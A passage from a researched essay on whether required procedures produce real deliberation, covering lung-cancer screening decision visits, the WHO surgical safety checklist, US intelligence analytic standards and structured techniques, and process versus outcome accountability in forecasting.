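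In one of the conversations that scored 0, the doctor brought up the patient's smoking history and said that insurers were now paying for the scan. The patient said "Okay" and the doctor moved on. The lung specialist who scored 17 explained why chest X-rays had been disappointing, said the radiation dose was low, and asked whether the patient was agreeable. The recommendation was courteous but gave the patient almost nothing to weigh against the scan.

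Fourteen conversations with ten doctors is a tiny sample, and all the patients were white. The OPTION scale is also demanding. Brenner and colleagues cite a review of 29 studies of other medical decisions in which the average score was only 23. Some of the recordings predate the rule. Still, none of the conversations with the seven Medicare patients covered what the rule required, and their average score was 6, the same as for the other patients.

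Brenner and colleagues had no access to the patients' records or bills, so they couldn't tell whether any of these doctors later documented a shared decision. The study is good evidence that the conversation was missing, but no evidence that records were false.

### Who billed for the visit

Claims data include a record of the visit for few patients, although it was a condition of payment. Yee, in *HPI*, describes a study by YoonKyung Chung and colleagues at the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute (HPI) that used a 5% sample of Medicare patients. Of the 22,670 who had a first screening scan between 2016 and 2019, only 11.4% had a documented visit in the 90 days before it. The share levelled out at 12.1%.

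Unlike the emergency doctors who recorded examinations nobody saw, the lung-screening clinicians left a required box empty, probably because doing so had few consequences. Chung and colleagues name unclear enforcement and lack of time as possible reasons. Some of the missing visits may have taken place without being recorded. Yee's *How often does shared decision-making occur for lung screening?* reports a study suggesting that these talks take place more often than health records show, which fits the many omissions that Weiner's actors found in ordinary notes.

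Patients with a documented visit had a 26.5% higher rate of repeat screening in the first year and a 32.5% higher rate by the fourth. Chung and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and practices, but the visits weren't randomly assigned. A practice organised enough to bill for a visit may also be better at sending reminders. Everyone in the sample had already had a scan, so the study can't show whether the visit changed anyone's decision.

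*Clinician and Patient Characteristics Associated With Lung Cancer Screening* (Goodwin and Li, 2020) comes closer to that question. Of 11,699 Medicare patients with a billed visit, 64.3% had a scan within three months.

| Who held the visit | Patients | Had a scan within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 172 | 93.0% |
| Nurse practitioner | 2,738 | 80.1% |
| Lung specialist | 1,810 | 56.4% |
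| Family doctor | 3,234 | 53.9% |
| Any clinician the patient had seen in the past year | 6,446 | 55.5% |
| Any clinician new to the patient | 5,253 | 75.1% |

More than a third of these patients had no scan, which is some evidence that the visits were more than a formality, though illness, cost or a missed appointment could explain some of the missing scans. If patients' own risks and values decided whether they had a scan, it shouldn't matter much which clinician they saw, but Goodwin and Li attribute 27% of the variation to the individual clinician.

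What the radiologists said may have had little effect on their 93%. Patients who reach a radiologist have usually already been sent for a scan. They can still refuse, but few will, and a discussion that late is often a formality. Brenner and colleagues make the same point with two studies of decision aids. In a primary care practice, half of the eligible patients who watched a video wanted to be screened. At a specialist screening centre, 95% did after thorough counselling. Many of the centre's patients may have weighed up the decision beforehand, but little was left to decide by the time they were counselled.

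### What patients understood

Patients' satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they were informed. *Shared Decision-Making for Lung Cancer Screening* (Nishi, Lowenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 266 recently screened patients at two academic centres in the south central United States. On average, they answered 41.4% of the knowledge questions correctly. While 68.3% recalled a clinician presenting the benefits of screening, only 20.8% recalled hearing about harms. Yet 86.6% said they had been as involved in the decision as they wanted, so a reviewer who measured shared decision-making by asking patients whether they felt included would have rated these centres highly.

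Of the same patients, 85.3% said a clinician had discussed quitting or staying off cigarettes. That was also on Medicare's list, but doctors have been giving that advice for decades without needing a rule. These clinicians skipped the part of the discussion that might have persuaded someone not to have the scan.

A proper conversation does seem to teach patients about the hazards of lung screening. The Hospitalist reports on a study led by Peter Mazzone in which 38.4% of patients could name at least one hazard before a dedicated counselling visit, 90.4% could straight afterwards, and 78.6% could a month later.

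*Implementing a Telehealth Shared Counseling and Decision-Making Visit for Lung Cancer Screening* describes a veterans' hospital that held the counseling in separate phone calls, 105 of them between November 2020 and July 2022. The staff recorded 27 calls and checked them against seven topics from Medicare's list. On average, a call covered 6.2 of the seven. Of the 37 veterans who returned a survey, 86% correctly answered the question about overdiagnosis and 84% the one about false positives, but their overall score was only 53%. Two knew roughly how much screening lowers the risk of dying of lung cancer, and most of the rest overestimated it or didn't know. Callers also left out lower mortality more often than any other topic, in about four out of ten calls.

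These veterans knew the drawbacks of screening but overestimated its benefit, which is a poor basis for weighing the two. A checklist of topics can't show this, because a caller can tick "benefit" by saying that screening saves lives without saying how many.

*Factors Associated With Declining Lung Cancer Screening After Discussion With a Physician*, a study of 43,257 veterans at 30 facilities, relied on a box in the electronic record where clinicians mark whether a patient accepts or declines screening. The researchers worried that some clinicians clicked "patient declines LCS" (lung cancer screening) to clear the reminder without offering screening. They checked a random sample of notes, but most had no details of the discussion. Of the patients marked as accepting, 71.6% later had a scan, compared with 3.5% of those marked as declining. The box therefore predicts very well who will be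 scanned, but the low figure doesn't show that clinicians offered screening to the patients marked as declining, since patients rarely get a scan that nobody has offered.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

In surgery, by contrast, almost everyone completed the paperwork. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team reviews aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Many items are easy to verify at a glance, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. Others are meant to make people speak. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what could go wrong in the operation.

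Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published the first international trial of the checklist in 2009. Eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania, recorded surgical patients' outcomes before and after adopting it. David Urbach and colleagues repeated the comparison on a far larger scale in 2014, using Ontario's health records for 101 hospitals to compare the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with the three months after.

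| | Eight hospitals (Haynes) | Ontario (Urbach) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The trial found a very large effect for a one-page checklist, but the result rested on few deaths, about 56 before and 32 after. The trial had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement at its eight hospitals in the same months would have been credited to the checklist. The surgical teams may also have taken more care because researchers were following them. The share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps tracked in the trial rose from 34% to 57%, a large improvement that still seems too small to halve the death rate by itself.

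Ontario's small improvements could easily be due to chance. For deaths, the data were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out a halving.

### Why the checklist did so little in Ontario

In an editorial published with the Ontario study, Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety research, argued that the most likely explanation for its results was that teams weren't really using the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in more than 90% of operations, but they were reporting on themselves, and the province published the figures. Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating rooms, so nobody knows how often teams actually talked through the checklist.

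Observers elsewhere have found that such figures can be very unreliable. In a study published in 2012, Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Houston. The hospital's records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist in every operation. The observers saw no team carry out all 13 items, and teams completed about four on average.

Compliance in Britain was better but still far from complete. Observers led by Sharon Pickering attended 294 operations at five hospitals and reported in 2013 that teams attempted the pause before incision in 87% of them. Teams shared all the required information in 55% of those pauses, and they attempted the final check in 9% of operations. A larger study by Stephanie Russ and colleagues, at ten English hospitals, found that someone who should have been there was absent in more than 40% of cases.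 In more than 70%, the team didn't stop what they were doing, although reading the list aloud to people who are busy with something else still meets the letter of the requirement.

This evidence shows that a reported rate near 100% is compatible with almost any level of use, but it doesn't prove that Ontario's teams behaved like Houston's. When every hospital reports such a rate, it doesn't distinguish the hospitals where teams talk from the rest, just as the list of alternatives no longer distinguished the hundred memos from one another.

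Another possible explanation is that three months was too short. A surgeon with 25 years' experience may need longer to start asking the junior nurse for concerns, and a study that started counting at adoption would mostly capture the awkward early phase. Or Ontario may have had less to gain. Its death rate before the checklist was less than half the rate in the eight hospitals, some of which were in poor countries and had lacked basic safety steps. In the international trial, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four poorer sites and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four richer ones, where the change could have been due to chance.

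The low baseline explains the result for deaths better than for complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at the richer sites. Ontario's complication rate of under 4% is probably partly due to how complications were counted, since routine health records miss many problems that a researcher following the patient would catch.

Later studies have mostly favoured the checklist, with some exceptions. In a trial published in 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues had surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals start using it one after another in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Norway is a rich country with good hospitals, so this suggests that the checklist can help well-equipped hospitals too. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0% overall, but the change was not statistically significant. In the same year, Bradley Reames and colleagues found no improvement from a Michigan programme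 built around a checklist.

A 2012 study of more than 25,000 patients by Wilton van Klei and colleagues examined how fully teams at a Dutch university hospital completed the checklist. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with a fully completed one had less than half the odds of dying, while those with a partly completed one did no better. This looks like strong support for Leape, although some of the gap may reflect which patients got the full checklist rather than its effect, because sicker patients and emergencies leave less time for paperwork. The study adjusted for such differences only as far as its data allowed.

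### Where the talk happened

The places with good evidence of a real conversation had set aside time for it and assigned a person to it. The veterans' hospital made a separate phone call, and Mazzone's patients came in for a counselling visit. Brenner's doctors had to fit screening into a visit about something else, usually an existing illness. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that clinicians generally value shared decisions but say they lack time for them. Reuland, in the UNC Lineberger article, concluded that guidelines and payment rules are not enough, and that support staff should take on some of the work.

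It also matters whether the people involved can still change their plans. When a family doctor raises screening at a check-up, nothing has been booked. An operating team is heavily committed to the operation by the time it is about to make the incision. The checklist is aimed at smaller decisions that are still open, such as whether to give antibiotics or wait for more blood, so it can be useful without making anyone reconsider the surgery.

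Hospitals that chose the checklist and adapted it seem to have done better than hospitals that were ordered to use it. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped them fit the checklist to their own routines. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that the death rate after inpatient surgery at those hospitals fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years, while at the state's other hospitals it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. Hospitals that volunteer for a programme and complete it are probably better run to begin with, so the checklist is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

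The other difference is that someone listened to what staff said. The veterans' hospital scored its own recordings, whereas Medicare had only claims and records, and Ontario relied on hospitals' own reports. After learning that its reported 100% adherence was really about 30%, the Houston hospital revised the checklist, trained its staff and kept sending observers. Luke Putnam, Levy and colleagues reported in 2014 that adherence rose from 30% to 78% and then to 96%. Those figures come from observers in the operating room, and the teams may do less when nobody is watching.

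## Analytic standards in United States intelligence agencies

An observer can hear a surgical team go through its checklist, but intelligence analysts do most of their reasoning silently, so reviewers have little to judge except the finished paper. American intelligence agencies therefore score their papers against a common list of standards, one of which requires analysts to consider alternatives to their conclusions.

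### From the Iraq estimate to Directive 203

In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded five months later, and its inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In 2004 a Senate committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them.

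The estimate included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau alongside the main judgement. The bureau thought the evidence did not amount to a compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. A reviewer checking whether the estimate mentioned alternative views could therefore have marked that requirement as met.

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, partly because of Iraq and partly because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act led to a new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, and called for checks on whether analysts used all available sources, described how reliable those sources were, stated their uncertainty, kept evidence apart from assumptions, and included alternative analyses where appropriate. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci,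 Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) traces how Thomas Fingar, the office's first head of analysis, oversaw the expansion of that list into Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the office issued in 2007 and revised in 2015.

They also report that many scholars blamed politicians more than analysts. One piece of evidence concerns Curve Ball, the informant behind the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The only American intelligence official who had met him wrote to the CIA with doubts about his credibility. The deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, but that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". A warning written on those terms would have no effect on the decision, but a reviewer who saw only the finished paper would count it as a properly stated caveat.

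### Nine standards and no score for being right

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, sets out nine standards of tradecraft, the agencies' word for professional method. An analytic paper should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources
2. express and explain uncertainty
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgements
4. incorporate analysis of alternatives
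5. show its relevance to the reader and address implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how its judgements have changed, or not, since earlier papers
8. make accurate judgements
9. use charts, maps and other visuals where they help.

A reviewer can check parts of this list in seconds. For example, analysts who put a likelihood into words must use a fixed vocabulary in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%.

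The fourth standard takes more judgement to apply. The 2007 version required alternative analysis "where appropriate", and the 2015 version dropped those words. Analysts should now identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should discuss, for example, each alternative's assumptions and likelihood. They should also name indicators, which are observable events that would make an alternative more or less likely.

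Analysts can easily meet a requirement to list alternatives, but it is harder to fake indicators, which are developments that could change the conclusion. When an analyst writes that an attack will look less likely if the reservists go home, readers can later check whether they went home and whether the agency changed its mind. The directive warns analysts against boilerplate, but only under the seventh standard.

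Every agency must review its own papers against the standards. ODNI also runs a review across all the agencies and reports the findings to Congress. Its reviewers rate each paper on each standard as poor (0 points), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3), using a scale that describes what counts as each rating. Two reviewers mark each paper and discuss their marks, and a third checks the result.

The scale rates accuracy with one of three labels instead of a number. The labels, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", describe how a judgement is worded, regardless of whether it came true, so an analyst can lose points for a poor chart but not for a wrong conclusion.

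According to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, the agencies' review programmes do not try to assess accuracy. One reason is that a reviewer would have to know the right answer at the time of the review, and reviewers who did know it would be prone to outcome bias. A careless accuracy score would also reward analysts for easy calls and punish them for taking on hard ones.

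In 2008 Fingar said that data on thousands of papers showed that "in aggregate, we're getting better". Marcoci and colleagues ask what "better" means. Higher scores could mean better reasoning or, as with the hundred memos, only more of what reviewers look for. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers described the agencies' reliance on process standards as "a massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow the rules will make more accurate judgements. Tetlock and others have also examined this assumption in experiments with forecasters.

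### Whether reviewers agree with one another

If two reviewers give the same paper very different scores, the scores can't be of much use in judging the paper. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman ran what they believed were the first published tests of whether reviewers' scores agree.

In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London marked 27 reports on invented intelligence problems. Three students marked each report, after having about half an hour to read the rating scale. In the second experiment, 36 other students marked 13 of the same reports after 45 minutes of practice, in which groups of two or three scored a sample report and argued until they agreed.

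The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which usually runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between markers. They also compared the students' marks with ratings from more experienced judges, members of the research team who knew the problems well. They added up the marks in two ways, one with all standards weighted equally and one with more weight on evidence and reasoning.

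| | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among markers, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among markers, unequal weights | 0 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with experienced judges, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with experienced judges, unequal weights | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Students with less than an hour of practice, far less training than real reviewers have, used the directive's standards to reach scores that broadly matched informed opinion. This supports the directive against some critics, who had dismissed the standards as vague common sense.

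Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect of practice on agreement. The researchers picked those 13 reports because markers had disagreed about them most in the first experiment, and reports chosen that way would tend to get more agreement the second time by chance alone. Students who practised together also later marked the same report, so habits they picked up from one another would look like agreement about the report. The sample was small, and the margin of error for the agreement score of 0.61 runs from below zero to 0.89.

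Practice helped markers agree about how reports handled uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals. They still disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources, whether its judgements were accurate and whether its logic was sound. People can apparently learn to agree on whether a report includes alternatives sooner than on whether its argument is sound.

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) used a stronger design. After two hours of training and discussion, fifteen experienced essay markers with postgraduate degrees in the humanities scored the same 64 reports over four days in Melbourne. The researchers left out the seventh standard because the reports were about invented problems, with no earlier papers to compare them with.

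Interrater reliability was 0.37 for a single rater, which the researchers class as poor. It rose to 0.61 when the marks of three raters were averaged and to 0.90 with all fifteen. Three raters who ignored the standard on visuals reached 0.76, about the same as six raters using the whole scale. A score from one reviewer is therefore weak evidence about a paper, but a score from three, the number involved in ODNI's procedure, is usable. Neither study used real intelligence papers or professional reviewers. Professionals' experience might improve reliability as much as harder material reduces it.

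Raters can also agree with each other because they are all counting the same superficial features. In a survey and a three-hour focus group after the marking, the Melbourne raters named box-ticking as one of their main complaints. One felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer did it badly. Another described a report that didn't address the question but scored very well because its message was so clear.

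A third complaint was that a writer who stated a probability without explaining it would be rated "fair", while one who explained it incorrectly could be rated lower. Marcoci and colleagues worried that this would encourage analysts to leave explanations out to be safe. The lower-rated paper can also be the more informative one, because it gives readers an explanation they can correct.

### RAND's reading of real papers

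The directive also requires analysts to use reasoning methods that reveal and reduce bias. Agencies have responded by teaching structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for setting out assumptions, hypotheses or scenarios. In a key assumptions check, analysts list the assumptions behind their conclusion and question each one. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups argue for rival conclusions.

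Artner, Girven and Bruce wanted to show how the agencies could find out whether these techniques help. As a pilot, they read 63 real papers and looked for signs that the writers had used one.

| Papers | Number read | Showed a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

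The RAND team chose the CIA because it was known for promoting structured analytic techniques, but 23 of the 29 CIA assessments the team reviewed showed no sign of them. Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, but nearly all the assessments included a note describing how the research was done. Analysts told the team that the techniques take too long, especially for papers with short deadlines. Supporters replied that analysts make up the time later, in editing and in getting other offices to agree.

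Papers written with a technique covered a wider range of outcomes and did clearly better on the fourth standard, which calls for alternatives. Those without one mostly assumed that current trends would continue, and many neither stated nor questioned that assumption. Seven years after the directive first called for alternatives, many of the sampled papers did little to meet the requirement, much as clinicians did little to meet Medicare's requirement for a lung-screening visit. The RAND team still thought many of the papers without techniques were incisive, and a few outstanding.

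The comparison can't show that the techniques caused the wider coverage. Analysts may choose scenario exercises for questions that obviously have several possible outcomes, and those exercises are designed to produce multiple scenarios. The sample was small, the ratings were the RAND team's own opinions, and nobody checked which papers turned out to be right.

Even the papers with alternatives left out much of their reasoning. Most of the scenario papers in the 2013 group didn't explain how the writers had arrived at the scenarios, or whether they came from a structured exercise or one expert's intuition. One CIA paper stated that two factors would be decisive but gave no reason for choosing them. Some papers listed indicators too general to observe or measure.

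One National Intelligence Council paper had a short box on alternative scenarios. Its authors had only low to moderate confidence in their key judgement, yet none of the scenarios directly contradicted it. Suppose a similar paper judges that a president will probably stay in power for another year, and its box offers three scenarios, in which the president stays with a bigger majority, stays but has to share power, or stays after a month of protests. A reviewer counting alternatives would find three, but not the important one, in which the president loses power. The RAND team did not interview the Council paper's authors, who may have discussed the missing scenario at length and left it out, but the box did not prepare readers for the key judgement being wrong.

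Staged disagreement can have a similar problem. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies of the devil's advocate technique, in which someone is assigned to argue against the group's view. The technique did not reliably make people re-examine their assumptions, and it sometimes left them more confident in their existing view. An analyst who has answered a colleague's half-hearted objections may feel that the conclusion has been tested.

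### A matrix of competing hypotheses

One of the best-known techniques is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out in a 1999 book. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks in each cell how well the evidence fits the explanation, from -2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative marks, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

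Suppose a foreign army has moved a brigade to the border, and an analyst must judge whether it is preparing an attack or holding an exercise.

| Evidence | Attack | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Field hospitals have moved forward | 2 | 0 |
| The army has cancelled all leave | 2 | 0 |
| Trucks have delivered live ammunition | 2 | 1 |
| The government has called up reservists | 2 | 0 |
| A third of the tanks have returned to barracks | -2 | -1 |
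| **Sum of negative marks** | **-2** | **-1** |

This rule ranks the exercise first, although four of the five pieces of evidence fit an attack better. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) uses the same set of marks, without the story, to show what the rule leaves out.

Heuer's reason was that people tend to collect evidence that fits the explanation they already favour, and much of that evidence fits the other explanations just as well. A contradiction is often more informative. The method also has a step in which analysts remove evidence that doesn't separate the hypotheses, but the field hospitals do separate them. As in the example of the hundred memos, evidence that is four times as likely before an attack as before an exercise should multiply the odds of an attack by four, whether the analyst thinks of it as supporting the attack or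 as counting against the exercise.

The marks are also coarse. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against explanation A and that three count somewhat more strongly against B. All three give A a total of -5, but they differ in how readily they use a mark of -2, so their totals for B are -6, -5 and -3. The first analyst therefore ranks A ahead, the second has a tie, and the third ranks B ahead.

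A completed grid looks like the product of thorough deliberation, and often is, but the analyst chooses both the rows and the marks. In the example, changing the mark for the tanks under "attack" from -2 to -1 produces a tie. An analyst who has already reached a conclusion can, perhaps without noticing, fill in a grid that justifies it after the fact.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts who had registered for a training course and had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, were trained in the method first and then had to use it on the test problem. The others did the problem before the training.

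The problem concerned an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned how common 12 characteristics, such as being employed or speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these a detained man had. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers calculated the correct answers from the same numbers, treating the characteristics as independent, and got 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

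| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between the rated and actual usefulness of each clue | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the safer conclusion is that the method didn't help. Neither group did well compared with random numbers, which would have been off by 33 points.

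Analysts who had filled in the grid did become much better at telling which clues were useful. In the other group, analysts who judged the clues well were also more accurate about the tribes, but in the grid group they were hardly more accurate. It seems that the grid made people examine the evidence properly, but that the adding-up rule, or something else about the procedure, kept what they had learned out of their answers. Mandel and colleagues had not expected this and want someone to repeat the study, since the result may not hold up with 25 people in each group. If it does, the grid was an odd kind of idle step, because the analysts weighed the evidence but their conclusions reflected little of that work.

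After the analysts had finished, the researchers tried to improve their answers. First they adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. If an analyst had given 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they took 5 points off each. This cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Then they averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Averaging the answers of groups of three gave most of the benefit of averaging all 50.

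Averaging random numbers reduced their error by an amount comparable to the 61%, because averages move towards the middle and the correct answers were not extreme. Someone who ignored all 12 clues and gave the tribes' shares of the population as the answer would have been off by 9.5 points, about the same as the pooled answer of 50 professionals. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not do, so their answers contained some real information.

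Neither step requires anyone to reason differently or write more, and neither earns credit under any of the nine standards. An agency could improve the numbers in its papers this way without raising the papers' scores.

### What defenders of the techniques reply

The usual defence is that these methods are better than nothing. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to work. That is a reasonable basis for trying a technique but much weaker support for requiring one, because a list of alternatives in a memo can also appear to remedy tunnel vision when it does not.

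Defenders can also object that the tribe problem was nothing like their work, in which evidence is patchy, sources lie, and nobody supplies percentages. Mandel and colleagues answer that they see no reason for a method that failed on an easy problem to succeed on a hard one. A stronger objection is that the experiment did not test the method's first step, which is to think of the possibilities, including those that nobody in the office has raised. The problem gave the analysts a complete list of four possible answers. An analyst who thought in 2002 that Iraq might have destroyed its weapons and hidden the fact would have gained more from that first step than from any calculation. The experiment still gives good reason to distrust the scoring rule.

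The researchers told analysts in the comparison group to consider how likely each hypothesis was, say which evidence mattered most and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. The experiment therefore compared the grid with an instruction to weigh the options in one's own words, and analysts given the instruction did at least as well. This result counts against the grid but mildly supports the fourth standard, which prescribes no particular technique.

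Another reply is that the method is meant to rank explanations, not to produce exact probabilities. The researchers checked the rankings too, and the two groups barely differed. Defenders of scenarios respond similarly to Tetlock's earlier finding that writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson say the agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. Artner and colleagues compare such analysis to the work of a football scout, who helps the coach beat the other team rather than forecasting the score. If accuracy is the wrong test, the agencies need other evidence that officials were better prepared, and RAND found that nobody was collecting it.

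Another fair criticism of the experiments is that most tested individuals, although the techniques are also meant for groups. The few earlier experiments with intelligence analysts don't settle whether the techniques work. In a study from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments and did little in the other. In a 2004 experiment, the competing-hypotheses method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no intelligence background. In a 2017 review of 12 core techniques, Stephen Coulthart found studies of only six. He judged the competing-hypotheses method effective, but Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the underlying studies were small or lacked proper control groups.

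Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suggest that current best practice may be making analysis worse, and they offer this as a set of hypotheses to test. There is too little evidence so far to show that the techniques agencies teach do much harm, or to justify the confidence with which they are taught.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

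Amendments since 2015 have required agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year and have strengthened the position of the ODNI ombudsman, who hears complaints about bias and political pressure. The larger recent changes concern the people who apply the standards. *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (Intelligence Online, 2026) describes an October 2026 reorganisation of ODNI analysis that gave more power to the head of analysis, Trent Maul, while the office's relations with the CIA and the White House remained tense. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reports critics' view that the president is dismantling much of what the agencies built after 2001.

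Officials have also applied the standards to old reports. In July 2025 the CIA published a review of the tradecraft behind the agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. It criticised the rushed process and the high confidence that the CIA and the FBI had placed in one of the judgements. *Okay, here is the truth* (Seruga, 2026), a post on X praising the CIA's director, claims that a review of about 300 of the agency's reports found 19 in breach of Directive 203, and that the agency deleted 17 and revised two. The post is partisan, so it is weak evidence for those figures.

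Such reviews may well find real faults, but the result depends heavily on which papers the reviewers choose and how many people score each one. Single raters in Melbourne agreed poorly with one another even about invented problems in which nobody had a political stake, so one reviewer's low score would be a weak reason to withdraw a report.

Fear may affect what analysts write. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that analysts are learning from firings and the loss of security clearances that "silence is the only job security". A frightened analyst can still meet the fourth standard by listing alternatives that people in power would not object to. The resulting paper would look much like the one with the box of harmless scenarios, and the rating scale cannot show which alternative the analyst was afraid to include.

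Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable output gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Edmondson expects this to cause few immediate errors. If so, a reviewer reading one finished paper at a time would be unlikely to notice the problem.

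## Forecasters judged on their reasoning or on their results

Nobody has randomly assigned some intelligence analysts to be scored on their process and others on their accuracy, so the agencies' experience can't show how the scoring itself affects people's thinking. Psychologists have made that comparison in the laboratory, and once in a ten-month forecasting tournament.

Process accountability requires forecasters to answer for how they reasoned, and outcome accountability for how accurate their forecasts were. An investor would have to explain why the fund bought certain shares in the first case and show what the shares earned in the second. Hybrid accountability combines the two.

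### What the laboratory found

For a long time, experiments favoured process accountability. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people who expected to explain how they reached their judgements were more consistent than people who expected a score for accuracy. They were also better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities more closely matched how often things turned out to be true. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without guidance. Other researchers found that process accountability made people less likely to keep putting money into a failing choice.

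Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock were more cautious in their 1999 review of the field, reporting that accountability can amplify biases as well as reduce them (Hall, 2015). They concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know.

An experiment published by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger in 1989 shows why those conditions matter. People who knew their audience's views on a controversial issue shifted towards them. People who didn't know them thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections. People who had already committed to a position spent most of their effort defending it with after-the-fact reasons.

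A written rubric tells people what their evaluators want. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most laboratory participants had no idea which procedures their evaluators considered good, whereas organisations usually have well-defined norms and teach them to newcomers. Experimenters also often interviewed the process groups about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while some outcome groups only got a cash bonus. The advantage that process accountability showed in the laboratory may therefore not carry over to hospitals or intelligence agencies.

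### Ten months of questions about world events

Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov, Shefali Patil, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock published a more realistic test in 2017, run inside a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder. From August 2014 to June 2015, volunteers gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile before June, and could change each forecast until the question closed.

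The 1,850 forecasters were mostly well-educated American men. All took a 90-minute online forecasting course that taught habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three kinds of scoring. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams, but teamwork did not significantly change the effect of the scoring.

**Outcome scoring.** These forecasters learned that only accuracy counted, however they achieved it. When a question closed, they received a Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities they gave and what happened. If someone gives a 75% chance that a parliament will ratify a treaty and it does, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If the parliament rejects the treaty, the score is 1.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and always answering 50% earns 0.5.

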